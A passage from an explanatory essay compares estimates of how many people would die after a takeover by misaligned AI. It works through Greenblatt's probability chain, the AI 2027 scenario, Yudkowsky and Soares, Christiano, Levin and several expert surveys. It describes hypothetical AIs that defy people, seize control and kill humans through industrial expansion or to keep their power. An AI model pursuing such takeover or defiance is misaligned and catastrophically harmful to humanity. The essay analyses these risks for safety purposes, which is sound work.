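| Why it starts killing | People are in the way of its industry | It wants to weaken people and prevent rival AIs |
| When the last people die | Soon after the killing begins | After the AI becomes superintelligent, at least two years later |

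In both stories, the AIs don't need a robot army to gain power, but robots have replaced human workers before the last people die. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, the AI kills people once it has built enough robots.

The dates in AI 2027 look early. Its million robots a month is 12 million a year, while Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year was plausible by the end of 2030, two years later than in the scenario. The comparison is rough because the scenario's robots need not all be humanoid and superintelligences manage the factories. Slower robot production would probably let people live longer, but it wouldn't change how the scenario ends.

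Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow their story. In *Resources for Part II*, from the book's online supplement, they point out that a path soon becomes very unlikely as a storyteller adds choices, even if each is plausible. For example, ten steps that each have an 80% chance have only an 11% chance of all happening. They argue that the ending is easier to predict because many paths lead to it. They also say that they chose an especially slow scenario, and that Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent almost at once (*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*).

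Some writers compare a contest with a superintelligence to playing chess against the program Stockfish. You can predict that you will lose even though you can't predict its moves. This is a good argument that people would lose such a contest, but a weaker argument that they would die. Losing at chess is a single outcome, while people who lost control might be killed, confined or left alone.

Both stories assume that the AI has almost no concern for people. AI 2027 says so directly and compares its AI's attitude to how most humans feel about insects. If the AI had cared slightly about people, it could have put them in shelters in 2030 instead of killing them. Most of the many paths to extinction depend on this same assumption, so if it is wrong, they are much less useful as evidence.

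### Greenblatt's estimate

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about 50% of people on average. He calls the notes speculative and low-effort, but he gives a number for nearly every step, so readers can see where they disagree.

He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people at about 85%. This motive might come from its training, or from trade with someone else who cares about people. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or racing against rivals. The chance that people have this protection and that it works is therefore

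0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or roughly 70%.

Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares about people a lot more, enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources for them. Caring that much would usually outweigh impatience or competition, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. He also allows for the chance that the AI might not want to expand quickly, and arrives at a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

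He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI wants people dead, or wants to do something just as bad to them. Finally, if people survive these dangers, he gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone. An AI with only partial control might exterminate people to keep its power. Several rogue AIs might also attempt takeovers, making it more likely that at least one would gain from mass killing.

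| Cause | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% of the remaining 81%, or about 4% |
| Total | About 23%, which Greenblatt gives as roughly 25% |

In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Average deaths over all cases are then

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

The average combines cases in which everyone dies with others in which hardly anyone does, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably die. The takeover alone, for example, might kill most people or almost nobody. Greenblatt notes that an AI might have a reason to kill fewer people if it needed human allies for a while.

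### Why other people's numbers differ

Greenblatt's estimate depends most on the 85%. The table shows how the estimate changes as that number varies, keeping his 15% chance that the motive isn't enough. The table leaves out AIs that don't want to expand quickly, so its result for 85% is slightly higher than his own 25%.

| Chance that the AI has any motive to spare people | Chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity |
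| --- | --- |
| 99% | 16% |
| 85% | 28% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 15% | 87% |
| 1% | 99% |

A reader of Greenblatt's notes agreed with his reasoning but put the chance that AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10 to 15%. That change alone raises the estimated chance of extinction from about 25% to nearly 90%. Christiano could understand someone putting the chance of slight concern as low as 50%, but not 10%.

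Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty belongs near the bottom of the table. Soares expects that an AI with slight concern for humans would replace them with something it liked better. In Greenblatt's terms, he thinks a small motive would almost never be enough to keep humans alive. Few of the other numbers matter much to someone who believes this.

Christiano wrote that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, and put the chance closer to 50% than to 99%. This resembles Greenblatt's 50%, but Greenblatt's figure is the average share of people who die. The two estimates are compatible, since a takeover that killed two billion people would count fully towards Christiano's figure but as only 25% in Greenblatt's average. They disagree more about the cause. Christiano expects most deaths to come from conflict, either between powerful AIs or between people and an AI too weak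 to win without killing many of them, while Greenblatt attributes most of the risk of extinction to industrial expansion.

Levin, in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%. Levin expects either few deaths or almost total extermination, for several reasons:

- People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back. They would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.
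- Armies, hospitals and power grids can hold deaths down for a long time and then fail all at once.
- A superintelligence powerful enough to kill half of humanity would probably be powerful enough to kill everyone. Levin compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board.
- Today's AIs often behave irrationally when they defy people, so a future one might not calculate how little it would lose by sparing them.

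The argument that an AI would kill people to stop them from fighting back applies most strongly to an AI with only just enough power to win. In AI 2027, people hand over their armies and governments before they have any reason to fight. An AI in that position could disarm them without killing them, if it cared enough to do so.

Levin's 89% also seems to depend on what counts as a takeover. Levin gives a 29% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny number in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If only the cases in the first two groups are takeovers, and half of humanity dies on average in the second, expected deaths are

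(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

But some takeovers might kill hardly anyone. If these made up a third of the 63%, the same calculation would give 57%, not far from Greenblatt's 50%. Part of the disagreement may therefore be over definitions. Levin's figure also includes cases in which a few people survive in captivity, so it isn't a probability of extinction.

### What surveys measure

Survey questions rarely cover what would happen after an AI takeover. They are usually about the overall chance of a disaster, which also depends on how likely a takeover is. A 5% estimate of extinction risk could come from someone who thinks a takeover has a 5% chance of happening and would certainly kill everyone, or from someone who thinks it has a 20% chance of happening and would then have a 25% chance of killing everyone. The overall estimate therefore doesn't show how deadly either person thinks a takeover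 would be.

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. If a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, the chance of a takeover in that period that leads to extinction is about 9%.

The best-known survey of AI researchers combines extinction with loss of control by asking about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer in 2023 was 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the fourth. A researcher who expected people to live comfortably but without power could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

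The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that their framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Differently worded questions got similar answers, which partly addresses his objection by showing that the result doesn't depend on one badly chosen phrase. But every version asked about something like extinction, so merely raising the subject could still have affected the answers. People who dislike such questions may also be less likely to answer them.

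A smaller survey from February 2026 has the same ambiguity. At a meeting of leading figures in existential risk work, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Many of them had presumably chosen this work because they thought the risk was high. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count people as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

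Other forecasts cover only deaths. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI progressed. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, while in the slow scenario it is still only a capable assistant.

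| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A takeover in which nobody died would not count in this table, even if people never regained control, but a catastrophe that people caused using AI could. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts: people weaponising powerful AI and people losing control of it. The table doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each.

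In an older forecasting tournament, held in 2022, participants estimated the chances of mass death and near-extinction separately. AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100, and 3% for AI reducing the population below 5,000. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Both groups thought near-extinction was about a fifth to a quarter as likely as mass death. This fits RAND's view that killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people, though it doesn't show what either group expected after a takeover.

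Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers and the few answers of exactly zero, forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

### How much are the numbers worth?

Nobody has measured any of the numbers in Greenblatt's estimate. No AI has ever taken control of the world, and there is no test for whether a future superintelligence would care slightly about people. Greenblatt's result depends most on this motive, but he ran out of time to discuss in detail why an AI might have it. The difference between 25% and 30% is therefore not meaningful, and changing one guess could be enough to move the estimate from 25% to 60%.

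The estimate is more useful for finding out why people disagree. It shows that arguments about nuclear weapons or robot factories would do little to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, but good evidence about whether an AI would care about people might. It also gives a reason to distrust near certainty in either direction. Someone who is almost sure that everyone would die has to be almost sure that no motive would protect people, while someone who is almost sure that people would survive has to rule out indifference, hostility, impatience, conflict between AIs and a violent takeover.

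Greenblatt thinks people should do much the same things whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%, since any survivors would still have lost control of their future. Christiano similarly considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. If a takeover would kill 25% of humanity on average, the measure saves 20 million lives on average, and if it would kill 90%, the measure saves 72 million. Either number would be an excellent reason to adopt the measure.

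Whether an AI would spare people after a takeover could matter to someone choosing between kinds of safety work. If it probably would, making the takeover itself less violent could save a large share of those who would otherwise die. If it would kill everyone a few years later anyway, the same work would mostly delay those deaths.

Vermeer doubts that probabilities of extinction help policymakers much, and he doesn't think the risk justifies shutting down AI development, because people care a lot about its benefits. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and funding AI safety research. These steps make sense at almost any of the probabilities above. But apart from safety research, they would help mainly against a weak AI or a human attacker, since a superintelligence that already ran the world's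 factories could undo them.
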